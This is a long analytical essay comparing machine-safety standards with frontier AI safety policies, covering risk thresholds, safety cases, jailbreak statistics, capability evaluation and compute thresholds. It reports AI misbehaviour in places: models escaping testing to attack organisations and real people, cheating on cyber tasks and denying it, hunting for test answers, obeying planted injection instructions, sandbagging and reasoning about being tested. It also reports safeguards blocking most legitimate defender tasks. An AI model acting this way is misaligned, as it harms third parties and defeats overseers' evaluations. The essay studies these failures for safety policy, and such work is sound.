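Setting a required level of reliability means deciding how much risk to accept. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) gives aviation as an example. The industry limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. This limit is at least ten times stricter than level e, and it counts only failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, whereas a failed machine control often hurts nobody.

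A similar *risk threshold* for AI would set an acceptable probability for a given amount of harm. Suppose a government will accept no more than one successful biological attack with a model's help in 10,000 years. Analysts expect ten serious attempts a year and think one in a hundred would succeed without safeguards. That would mean an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year, a thousand times the limit, so the safeguards may let through only one attempt in a thousand. If a more capable model would raise the success rate to one in ten, its safeguards may let through only one in 10,000. The required reliability rises with capability, as it does in ISO 13849-1.

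The arithmetic is easy, but every input except the limit is a guess, which is largely why the Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) summarises the opposing arguments. Existing thresholds are so vague that reasonable people could disagree about whether a model has crossed one, for example over what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" towards a weapon. Some researchers therefore want precise numerical risk thresholds, which outsiders could check more easily. The paper cites work on such thresholds by Koessler and colleagues, and a proposal by Campos and colleagues to define absolute risk above a stated baseline. The British government has recommended testable thresholds on which different observers with the same information would agree.

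Ziosi and colleagues compare the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. Under those standards, an organisation estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, then compares the result with criteria it has already set. The companies define their thresholds in terms of capabilities and leave the connection to likelihood and severity mostly implicit. A test may show that a model can help with laboratory work, but the companies do not explain in their policies how much more likely that help makes an attack. It is also unclear whether thresholds of the same rank represent equal risks in different areas, such as weapons and AI research.

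The policies also tend to be vague about how developers check their safeguards. Risk-management standards require an organisation to justify its choice of safeguards, evaluate how well they work and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most developers list the safeguards they might use but rarely explain how they plan to apply them. Ziosi and colleagues identify OpenAI as one of the few companies with an explicit plan for choosing safeguards and judging whether they are sufficient.

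However, companies could not simply adopt the existing standards, which are often abstract and predate general-purpose AI. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and several generations of models can appear in that time. The companies' policies also contain useful ideas that the standards lack, such as watching for early signs of a dangerous capability before running a full assessment. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards with the companies' policies.

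OpenAI's written policy has since moved in this direction. Its Frontier Governance Framework cites emerging risk-management standards, including ISO 42001, as an influence. But ISO 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI processes overall, so a company could follow it closely and still not have worked out how a test score translates into a risk.

### Safeguards without a service record

Designers of machine controls can calculate failure rates because manufacturers publish figures for parts such as switches and valves, and databases give typical values for many others. Without such data, designers would have to run the control system itself and count its failures, which would take a very long time. As a rule of thumb, if a device has run for *T* hours without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*T* per hour. Showing that a control system fails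 less than once in 10 million hours, the upper limit for level e, would therefore take 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 machines, each running 2,000 hours a year, would need 15 years.

Even then, the calculation works only if the failure rate stays constant. ISO's draft technical report on these calculations, ISO/DTR 13849-3, tells users to check that this assumption fits their system. The assumption fits AI safeguards badly. Developers replace their models within months, so a safeguard never builds up a long record with the same model. Whether a filter fails depends mainly on what people type, not on how long it has been running, and the failure rate can jump overnight if someone publishes a working jailbreak.

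Testers can count attempts instead of hours. To show that safeguards let through fewer than one attempt in 10,000, as in the biological weapons example, they would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes. Automated testing makes that many attempts practical. But the result would apply only to attempts like the ones in the test, and a determined attacker will look for something the testers did not try.

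Machine designers have a related problem, because not all failures are random. Some parts wear out, but DGUV also describes *systematic* failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, design or software. A low calculated failure rate doesn't help if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. For example, a single power surge can disable both of a machine's standard control units, even though having two seems to protect it well.

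ISO 13849-1 lists measures for avoiding or controlling systematic failures, such as testing, careful documentation and components that suit the environment, instead of calculating a rate for them. For software, the measures become stricter as the required performance level rises. DGUV advises having someone outside the project check the specification, and considers it a great advantage to use different kinds of hardware or software for the same job.

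An AI model's failures are mostly systematic in this sense, because they come from how the developer trained it, and every copy has the same weaknesses. The measures against systematic failures are therefore a better guide for AI than the table of hourly rates. They show that a standard can require more evidence for a greater hazard even when nobody can calculate how often the safeguard will fail.

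One of the measures for hydraulic valves could apply almost directly to AI safeguards. When a valve stays in one position for a long time, fine dirt can settle in its gaps and make it stick, so DGUV recommends operating such valves regularly, for example at least once every eight hours. An AI company could similarly test a monitor that looks for a rare kind of attack by adding harmless imitations of the attack to its traffic every day. The company could then learn quickly if a software update had stopped the monitor from working.

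### Making the argument without a number

A *safety case* combines such evidence into an argument that others can examine. It covers only a stated use, so a case for letting vetted researchers use a model may not justify publishing its weights. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough, and presents a safety case as one way to explain this.

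For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the main claim might be that releasing it to the public would not create an unacceptable risk. The developer would then break this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The model refuses dangerous requests, as shown by attacks from outside testers.
- A separate filter catches dangerous answers that the model fails to refuse, as shown by tests on a model that never refuses.
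- The same prompts seldom defeat both, as shown by tests of the two together.
- Thieves are unlikely to obtain the weights, as shown by attempted break-ins.

Laying the argument out like this makes the weak points easier to find. A reviewer may accept three of the claims but notice that the developer has never tested the model and filter together. The developer then knows what to test next. If a failure rate is available, the developer can include it as evidence, but can also make the case without one.

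The standard of evidence can also rise with the hazard. For a model that could cause only minor harm, the developer's own tests might be enough. A model that could help kill thousands of people might need months of adversarial testing by outside experts, two safeguards that work in different ways, and a review by people with no stake in the release. Pistillo wants frontier AI policies to require safety cases at several stages of development and deployment, with safeguards that depend on how much confidence each case provides.

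A weakness of safety cases is that the developer chooses the evidence and writes the argument. A machinery designer can compare a control system's calculated failure rate with the required level to see whether the system is reliable enough. But whether a safety case is good enough is a matter of judgement, and a well-written case for a dangerous model may persuade people.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

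OpenAI proposed a version of this for training on 28 September 2026, after the summer's break-in and the pauses that followed. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Before OpenAI starts or continues a large reinforcement learning run, the training team should make a documented case that covers three kinds of protection. The team should explain how it will avoid training bad behaviour into the model, for example by repairing tasks on which the model could score well by cheating. It also has to show how it will contain the model, which includes repeatedly trying to break the model's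 isolation and keeping records that nobody can alter. Finally, it should describe a monitoring system that catches the known kinds of misbehaviour.

Several of the rules guard against a team grading its own work. Another staff member looks for weaknesses in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the evidence. If a newly discovered security flaw undermines the case, OpenAI should immediately begin its plan for pausing the runs that depend on that case.

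The rule for alerts, like the rule for lift doors, makes stopping the default. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. In August, OpenAI had left that decision to its staff. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. As described, they specify what a safety case should cover but not how much stronger the evidence should be for a more dangerous model. In machinery, performance levels set the equivalent requirement.

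A day later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had e-mailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations. Executives told them the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. A safety case also depends heavily on the people who read it. A formal dissent report is harder to ignore than an e-mail, because the training team has to answer it. But the people who can veto a run are senior leaders of the same company and may be under the same pressure to meet a release date.

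## The case against a physical template: adversaries, copies and harm without a fixed ceiling

Machine safety standards set classes, force limits and performance levels for products that mostly hurt people by accident, one machine at a time. An AI model can help someone do harm on purpose, and its developer may run thousands of copies at once. A template based on these standards might therefore lead developers to guard against the wrong things. Few people have made this case in full, because few have proposed the template, but ISO, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum have each made parts of the case.

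### Harm without a ceiling

A robot arm can put no more energy into a brief impact than it is already carrying. The 15-kilogram arm described earlier carries about 13.6 joules at 1.35 metres per second, so an engineer can calculate the most an impact could do from the arm's mass and speed. A capability threshold cannot cap a model's harm in the way an energy limit caps the arm's, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well others have defended it.

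The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts much of this. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that a novice with excellent instructions still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, and that controls unrelated to AI may stop the attempt. The danger can also be greater than a model's capability suggests. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that attackers can do real harm without the most advanced models.

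OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) considers catastrophes including a wormable exploit, an attack that spreads from computer to computer by itself. If the number of infected computers doubled every hour, one would become about a million in 20 hours, with most of the spreading done by the victims' own machines. The same worm might barely spread a month later, once most owners had installed a fix.

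Energy limits are less complete than this contrast suggests, because a machine can release far more energy than it carries. An arm carrying 13.6 joules could knock someone off a platform, and an 80-kilogram person who falls three metres gains about 2,350 joules. At a large plant, a small motor can open the gate of a reservoir, and a million tonnes of water 50 metres above a town stores roughly 490 billion joules. Engineers who work on such plants have to consider the stored energy and the people it could reach, as well as the motor.

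A reservoir cannot release more water than it holds, and its operator can measure the level and lower it. An AI developer cannot measure potential harm in the same way, because it cannot count the world's vulnerable computers. An infection is a closer comparison because a virus multiplies in the people it reaches. Baker and Haddon likened energy to the polio virus as an agent of harm, but energy does not multiply in this way.

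The argument refutes any claim that a model below a threshold can do only limited harm, but thresholds can still serve as alarms. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the biological threshold this way, mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or more safeguards. The Forum also describes *outcome-based thresholds*, which start from a particular attack and ask how much the model would contribute to it. These take users and targets into account again, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and test. The argument does not apply to permission limits where all the harm passes through one system, so the refund agent's daily cap is a real ceiling on harm.

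### Accidents and attacks

ISO 12100 covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO/TR 22100-4, a 2018 technical report on IT security for machinery, explains that sabotage is neither, but a crime outside the scope of machine safety law and the standards that support it. Frontier AI policies are largely about people who want to commit crimes, so a template built for accidents would leave out much of what the policies are for.

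The omission matters because a safeguard that works against accidents can be useless against an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses the example of a checksum. The sender of a message adds up its digits and attaches the total. If noise on the line changes a digit, the total no longer matches and the receiver notices. But someone who alters the message deliberately can replace the total with one that matches.

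ISO calls machine safety a "rather static field" and IT security a "moving target". A manufacturer does most of the safety work before first supplying the machine, whereas security requires continuing work from the manufacturer, the integrator, the owner and service companies. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate terms and observes that the common theme of the safety standards is tolerable risk rather than keeping intruders out.

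OpenAI's test of Astra's refusals shows how much depends on the difference. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data. Astra faced the prompts without the other safeguards it has in normal use, and refused 91.5 per cent of those on cybersecurity. A machine guard that worked 91.5 per cent of the time would cut accidents to about a twelfth. An attacker, however, can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 30 tries would be:

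1 − 0.915³⁰ ≈ 0.93

Given the test's margin of error, this figure could be anywhere from 82 to 98 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of the same prompts and would reach 93 per cent after only five tries.

Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are could overstate or understate the chance of success. If 8.5 per cent of prompts always worked and the rest never did, someone who repeated one randomly chosen prompt 30 times would still have an 8.5 per cent chance. Trying 30 versions of the same trick may also add little to the chance of success. But a person can learn from each refusal or copy a published jailbreak. The prompts in the test were also unusually hard to block, so ordinary attempts may fail more often.

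Testers can avoid the assumption by measuring repeated attempts directly. The security company Gray Swan did so for prompt injection, using 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra. The match between Astra's figure and the jailbreak figure is a coincidence.

An attacker who gets past Astra's refusals must also get past other safeguards. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model reads those and blocks answers that OpenAI considers too dangerous. In higher-risk uses, detectors that read the model's internal activity can pause an answer partway through. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep trying. Four outside companies tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found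 some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The 93 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure a criminal's chance of getting a working attack out of Astra in 30 tries.

For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about any single answer because it expects an attacker to need help with many steps. The need for many steps gives protection only if the number of tries is limited. Suppose a project needs five forbidden answers, and each attempt to get one has an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success. With one try at each, the chance of getting all five is about four in a million. With 30 tries at each, it is about 70 per cent. A jailbreak that works for every question would make the number of steps almost irrelevant.

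Defenders of the template can answer that a threat is just one type of hazard. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes this point and argues that safety assessments can often include the security community's threat models. This works well for listing what could go wrong. Estimating the probability is harder, because an attacker looks for the weaker of two switches, whereas dust gets into a switch regardless of whether there is a second. The paper also warns that borrowing safety terms without the rigour behind them can create false assurance, which would apply to any AI filter advertised as "performance level d".

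Machine rules have also begun to cover attacks. ISO's 2018 report advised manufacturers to consider attackers, since someone with remote access could raise a machine's speed or force to a dangerous level. It suggests asking first whether the machine needs a connection. The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes protection a legal duty. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against deliberate corruption, and the machine must record any tampering with it.

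The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and industry has found its cybersecurity provisions difficult. In CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), machinery trade bodies were concerned that companies and authorities might interpret some requirements differently. IBF Solutions said the supporting standard, EN 50742, was still in its final vote. In its autumn 2026 webinar notice, *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, the Swedish research institute RISE still told companies to expect stricter cybersecurity requirements in January.

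These rules answer only part of the objection. They address outsiders tampering with a machine, and similar rules would help against stolen weights, altered software or prompt injection. But they don't stop an owner from deliberately driving a working forklift into somebody. In AI misuse, the attacker is often a customer who uses the product in the ordinary way, by typing requests into it.

### Many copies, one weakness

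Machine standards mostly set limits for one machine at a time. That is reasonable if switches in different factories fail independently. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy can defeat them all. Limiting the risk from each copy therefore does not limit the risk of a disaster involving many copies.

Two groups of machines can have the same expected number of failures but very different chances of many failing together. Suppose each of 1,000 machines has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing dangerously this year. If they fail independently, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If they all share a single flaw that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, the expected number is still one, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 1,000 fail together. The equivalent problem for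 AI models is a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests. OpenAI thinks some are likely to exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

Copies of a model can also influence one another, unlike two door switches. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on similar tasks. In 43 per cent of a sample, the model speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. The figure for Astra was under 4 per cent.

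In another test, agents with an unrelated browsing task could reach a simulated message board with instructions to leak private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of samples and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed them. That is a large improvement, although models sometimes recognise tests and OpenAI designed this one to provoke the behaviour.

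Machine safeguards can also fail together. The same dust can make two switches fail, and a faulty software update can reach a whole fleet of robots overnight. The EU regulation requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help investigators trace such an update. Designers can also make safeguards less alike. For example, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers that back them up, so that the two are less likely to miss the same request.

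Copying can even make repairs easier. A manufacturer with a bad door switch may have to send technicians to hundreds of factories, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can update every copy at once. Copying is therefore a reason to add limits on the whole fleet of hosted models and test for shared weaknesses. It is a much more serious objection when weights have been published or stolen, because nobody can recall the copies or update them all, and one successful method of removing the safeguards works on every copy.

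### The same skill for attack and defence

Nobody benefits from the force with which a robot strikes a worker's hand, but the ability to find flaws in a browser is useful both to the criminal who wants to exploit them and to the company that wants to repair them. Making a model worse at finding flaws would therefore make it less useful to defenders too. On this view, ISO's preference for reducing the hazard itself is bad advice for AI.

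OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that defensive and offensive cyber work often rely on the same knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum describes biological capabilities as often dual-use too, since a model that helps develop medicines may also lower the barriers to making a weapon.

Astra's results show how much safeguards can hinder legitimate work. Defenders often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real, to decide which repairs are urgent. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks with its default safeguards and 92 per cent with the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. The trade-off was milder in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, found that Astra's safeguards stopped 82.9 per cent of the requests it thought a model should refuse, up from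 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99 to 95.3 per cent.

Machines and AI are less different than they seem, because a machine's dangerous capabilities can also be useful. Hitting a person serves no purpose, but a bench press or a paper guillotine needs the speed and strength behind the blow to do its job. Machine designers usually solve this problem by keeping people away from the hazard. An AI developer cannot separate useful from harmful uses in this way, because a defender and a criminal may type the same request.

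The developer instead has to separate trusted users from everyone else. A key switch on a Class 4 laser does this on a small scale, and vetted access does it on a larger one. An unauthorized person can still get hold of the key. Similarly, OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted account, and the company requires individual defenders to turn on stronger account security before they can use the wider permissions.

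In April 2026, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI was arguing against restricting powerful cyber models to a small group of approved partners. In September it restricted Astra's advanced cyber functions in much the same way. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access, but that doesn't make the point about defenders wrong. Dual use is a good reason not to weaken every model automatically, but it does little to justify giving everyone the full capability, since most of the defensive benefit may come from a limited number of people a company can check.

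### Templates that plan for adversaries

Other fields already deal with stored energy, organisms that multiply and people who attack on purpose. Each could supply something that collaborative-robot standards lack.

| Field | What it would add | Where it fits AI badly |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial plants | Limits on the total hazard in one place, and protection for neighbours | Nobody can measure the total harm a model could release |
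| Biosafety and biosecurity | Containment of something that multiplies, and checks on who may handle it | Developers want millions of outsiders to use the model |
| Nuclear security | A defined attacker whom the safeguards must defeat | AI attackers can be anywhere, and their tools improve quickly |
| IT security | Continual testing and repair after release | Repairs do not reach stolen or published weights |

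Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidental infection. *Biosecurity* covers theft and deliberate release, and includes vetting staff and tracking dangerous samples. Nuclear power has a similar division. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that regulators set numerical limits on the risk of accidents. For sabotage, they use a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and possible help from insiders. Guards then practise against mock attackers.

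An AI policy could borrow this approach. It might require that a lone attacker with £10,000, six months and every published jailbreak be unable to get a working exploit for a hardened system from the model. For a more capable model, the policy could assume a better-funded group with a stolen trusted account. The requirement would still become stricter as the hazard grew, as in machine safety, but the developer would test against a stronger attacker instead of calculating a lower failure rate. OpenAI already tests its biological safeguards using scenarios with different pathogens and attackers. It keeps the details private in case they help someone cause harm, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the imagined attackers are strong enough.

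American burglary ratings for safes, such as TL-15 and TL-30, measure a physical safeguard by how many minutes its door resisted testers with specified tools. The computing time OpenAI uses to search for jailbreaks is a rough equivalent. One part of its automated testing of Astra used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours to run the model under test, excluding the attacking models. But OpenAI reports that its newer attackers find weaknesses with less computation. A jailbreak that took 200,000 chip-hours to find may therefore take far fewer next year, whereas a safe rated for 30 minutes will probably last about as long against the same tools.

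## Whether capability can be measured as force is

A standard that requires stronger safeguards for stronger hazards needs some way to tell how strong a hazard is. The three proposals for AI need this to different degrees. Capability classes depend on it entirely. Matching reliability to risk requires at least a rough estimate of the hazard to set how much evidence is needed, while a cap on an agent's refunds works without one.

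### How testers measure a robot's force

Suppose a robot's gripper could trap a worker's hand against a table. The tester fixes a measuring device where the hand would be and runs the robot into it. The device contains a force sensor and a spring, with a damping layer on top to imitate soft tissue. DGUV lists a spring stiffness for each region of the body, ranging from 150 newtons per millimetre for the forehead to 10 for the abdomen, with 75 for the hand. A push of 140 newtons, the clamping limit for a hand, compresses the hand spring by about 1.9 millimetres. The damping layer also varies, with 7 millimetres of fairly hard material for the neck and 21 millimetres of very soft material for the abdomen.

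A collision lasts a fraction of a second, so the device has to take readings quickly. Contact signals normally contain frequencies of up to 100 hertz, and DGUV asks for at least 1,000 readings a second, or ten per cycle at 100 hertz. A filter set at 100 hertz then weakens anything faster, reducing a 200-hertz vibration to about a sixteenth of its actual amplitude.

During the test, the robot runs at the worst settings its safety functions allow. For a clamped hand, the tester looks mainly at the force that remains after the first moment of contact, and for a free impact, mainly at the highest force. The tester measures pressure separately, and this usually determines whether the robot passes, because tools and workpieces have edges. The tester has to measure again after any change to the program or parts.

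The result is in newtons, which are the same in every factory. Anyone can check the device by resting a 10-kilogram weight on it, which should give a reading of about 98 newtons. A second tester who repeats the collision should get nearly the same result. DGUV has testers fix the device in place even for free impacts, where a person's arm would recoil, because otherwise the results would not be reproducible. DGUV also reports that swapping one spring for another changed the measured force only slightly. Testers may therefore use the 75-newton spring for every body region if the robot cannot reach anyone's head or neck.

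The method took some years to develop. In *Collaborative Robotics*, Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012) described an early prototype that copied the stiffness of different body regions, built while the limits were still in draft. The test methods published by the American robotics trade body RIA (2018) leave out any force from the person's own movement, and testers normally try only a few points of contact. Even so, an arm running a fixed program hits the device exactly as it would hit a hand.

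### What a capability score depends on

A capability evaluation uses a set of tasks instead of a collision. To test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, testers might collect 20 programs with known flaws, give the model a computer and some tools, limit its time, and count the flaws it exploits. They then have to decide whether that count meets a threshold written in words, such as "meaningful" help for a novice.

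The tasks are only a sample. A model that succeeds on 14 out of 20 scores 70 per cent, but its true success rate on problems of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent. More tasks would narrow that range but would not show that the tasks resemble a real attack. People who test robots also sample, but force usually changes gradually from one point of contact to the next, and they can pick out the sharp edges by eye. A model's abilities are much less even, and it may fail a task that looks easy and complete one that looks harder.

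The score also depends on what the testers give the model to work with. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. According to the summary, *scaffolding*, the software that developers build around a model, remains a key factor in what AI can do. Agents that can search or run code are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. So a tester with poor scaffolding will underestimate the model, and somebody may build better scaffolding after the test.

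Computing power at the time of use has a similar effect. Suppose a model finds a way into a certain program on one attempt in a hundred, and each attempt is independent. A tester who allows ten attempts has a 90 per cent chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who can pay for 500 has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, and can tell which attempt succeeded because the attack works. Extra attempts matter less in biology, where someone who gets 500 different answers may be unable to tell which one is right.

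Tests also stop showing how capable a model is once it can do everything in them. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not show how much further its abilities went, just as a force gauge cannot measure a force beyond the end of its scale.

Scores can also be too high. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. A review, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 looked online for the answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, and tried to decrypt the test data. This shows a different ability from the one the test was meant to measure.

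Anthropic's biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 ran into several of these problems at once. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reproducing work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had trouble with the software and tools around the model, which may have lowered their results for reasons largely unrelated to its ability.

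The model looks powerful when judged by the time it saved, but weak when judged by the feasibility of the plans. A robot can also get mixed results, but if it meets the force limit and exceeds the pressure limit, it fails. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's higher biological threshold, but objected that outsiders could not tell what score would have crossed it.

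### Acting without a clear reading

Anthropic had already faced this difficulty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could show that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but for Opus 4 it ruled out only the need for safeguards stronger than ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, and reserved the right to relax them if further tests showed that the model had not crossed it.

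The policy allowed for this by requiring the higher standard both for models that reached a threshold and for those that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. The developer therefore had to show that a model was weak enough for the lower standard, as it should when tests tend to underestimate capability. An engineer who cannot measure a robot's force can likewise put a fence around it.

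The approach makes sense when safeguards impose little burden. The new ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of dangerous biological and chemical material. Anthropic expected the classifiers to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and to block some legitimate requests by mistake. By February 2026, Anthropic considered the burden of ASL-3 reasonable but warned that the burden of higher levels might not be.

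### Models that suspect a test

A model's score could also be misleading if the model behaves differently under test. Models increasingly reason about whether they are being tested, a problem that does not arise with a robot arm running a fixed program.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, provides evidence of this. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

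The 96 per cent figure measures how often the question came up, not how often the model answered it correctly or whether it then acted differently. A model that recognises a test may still try as hard as it can. AISI also published the figure in research on whether monitors can catch misbehaving agents, so it is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 held back on a test of dangerous skills.

A model can also suspect a test without having recognised one. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In these, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would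 harm real people.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often such suspicions affect what a model does. It examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in transcripts from automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored how strongly any awareness of being tested was connected to the model's actions. This awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these figures, objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The model might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nothing was at stake.

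A model might deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. These experiments show that models can sandbag when testers supply a motive, but researchers don't yet know how often this happens in ordinary evaluations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats sandbagging as a separate question in its biological and chemical part.

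Sandbagging casts doubt only on a model's failures. If a model writes an exploit that breaks into a browser, and testers have ruled out cheating, it has that ability, whether or not it detected the test. Unfortunately, a frontier AI policy relies most on failures, because a low score lets a developer release a model without stronger safeguards.

### Counting computation instead

Lawmakers have often preferred to count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in its training data, and the result by six. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion such values, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

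6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This gives the regulator a number that the model cannot influence, and the developer can estimate it before training starts.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The rules for such models have applied since August 2025 and have been enforceable since August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). In the United States, a 2023 presidential order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, uses the same threshold.

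*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives figures for several well-known models. Those for OpenAI's two models are outside estimates.

| Model | Training operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The order of the models in the table is a poor guide to what they can do. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests with about a sixth of the computation. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4 but used only about three times as much computation.

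Better training methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. If they halved it every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to get more ability from less training. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, or adapt an existing model using typically less than 1 per cent of its original training computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can update its threshold without a new vote of the full Parliament. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but also more harmless ones.

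Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the European threshold and the revoked American one both leave it out. In an example with hypothetical numbers, Ansari describes an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass. A model trained with only 10²⁴ might match it by trying repeatedly or reasoning for longer. If so, a developer could offer the same ability while keeping training computation at a hundredth of the Californian threshold.

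A regulator could try to count the computation used both to train a model and to run it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth as many operations as another would get the same rating if it used a hundred times as many to answer. The paper calls the measure imperfect. Someone would have to choose the weights, and the right ones probably differ between writing exploits and planning laboratory work. The amount of computation used to run a model also depends on the customer, so the same model could have different ratings for different customers.

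### Rated power

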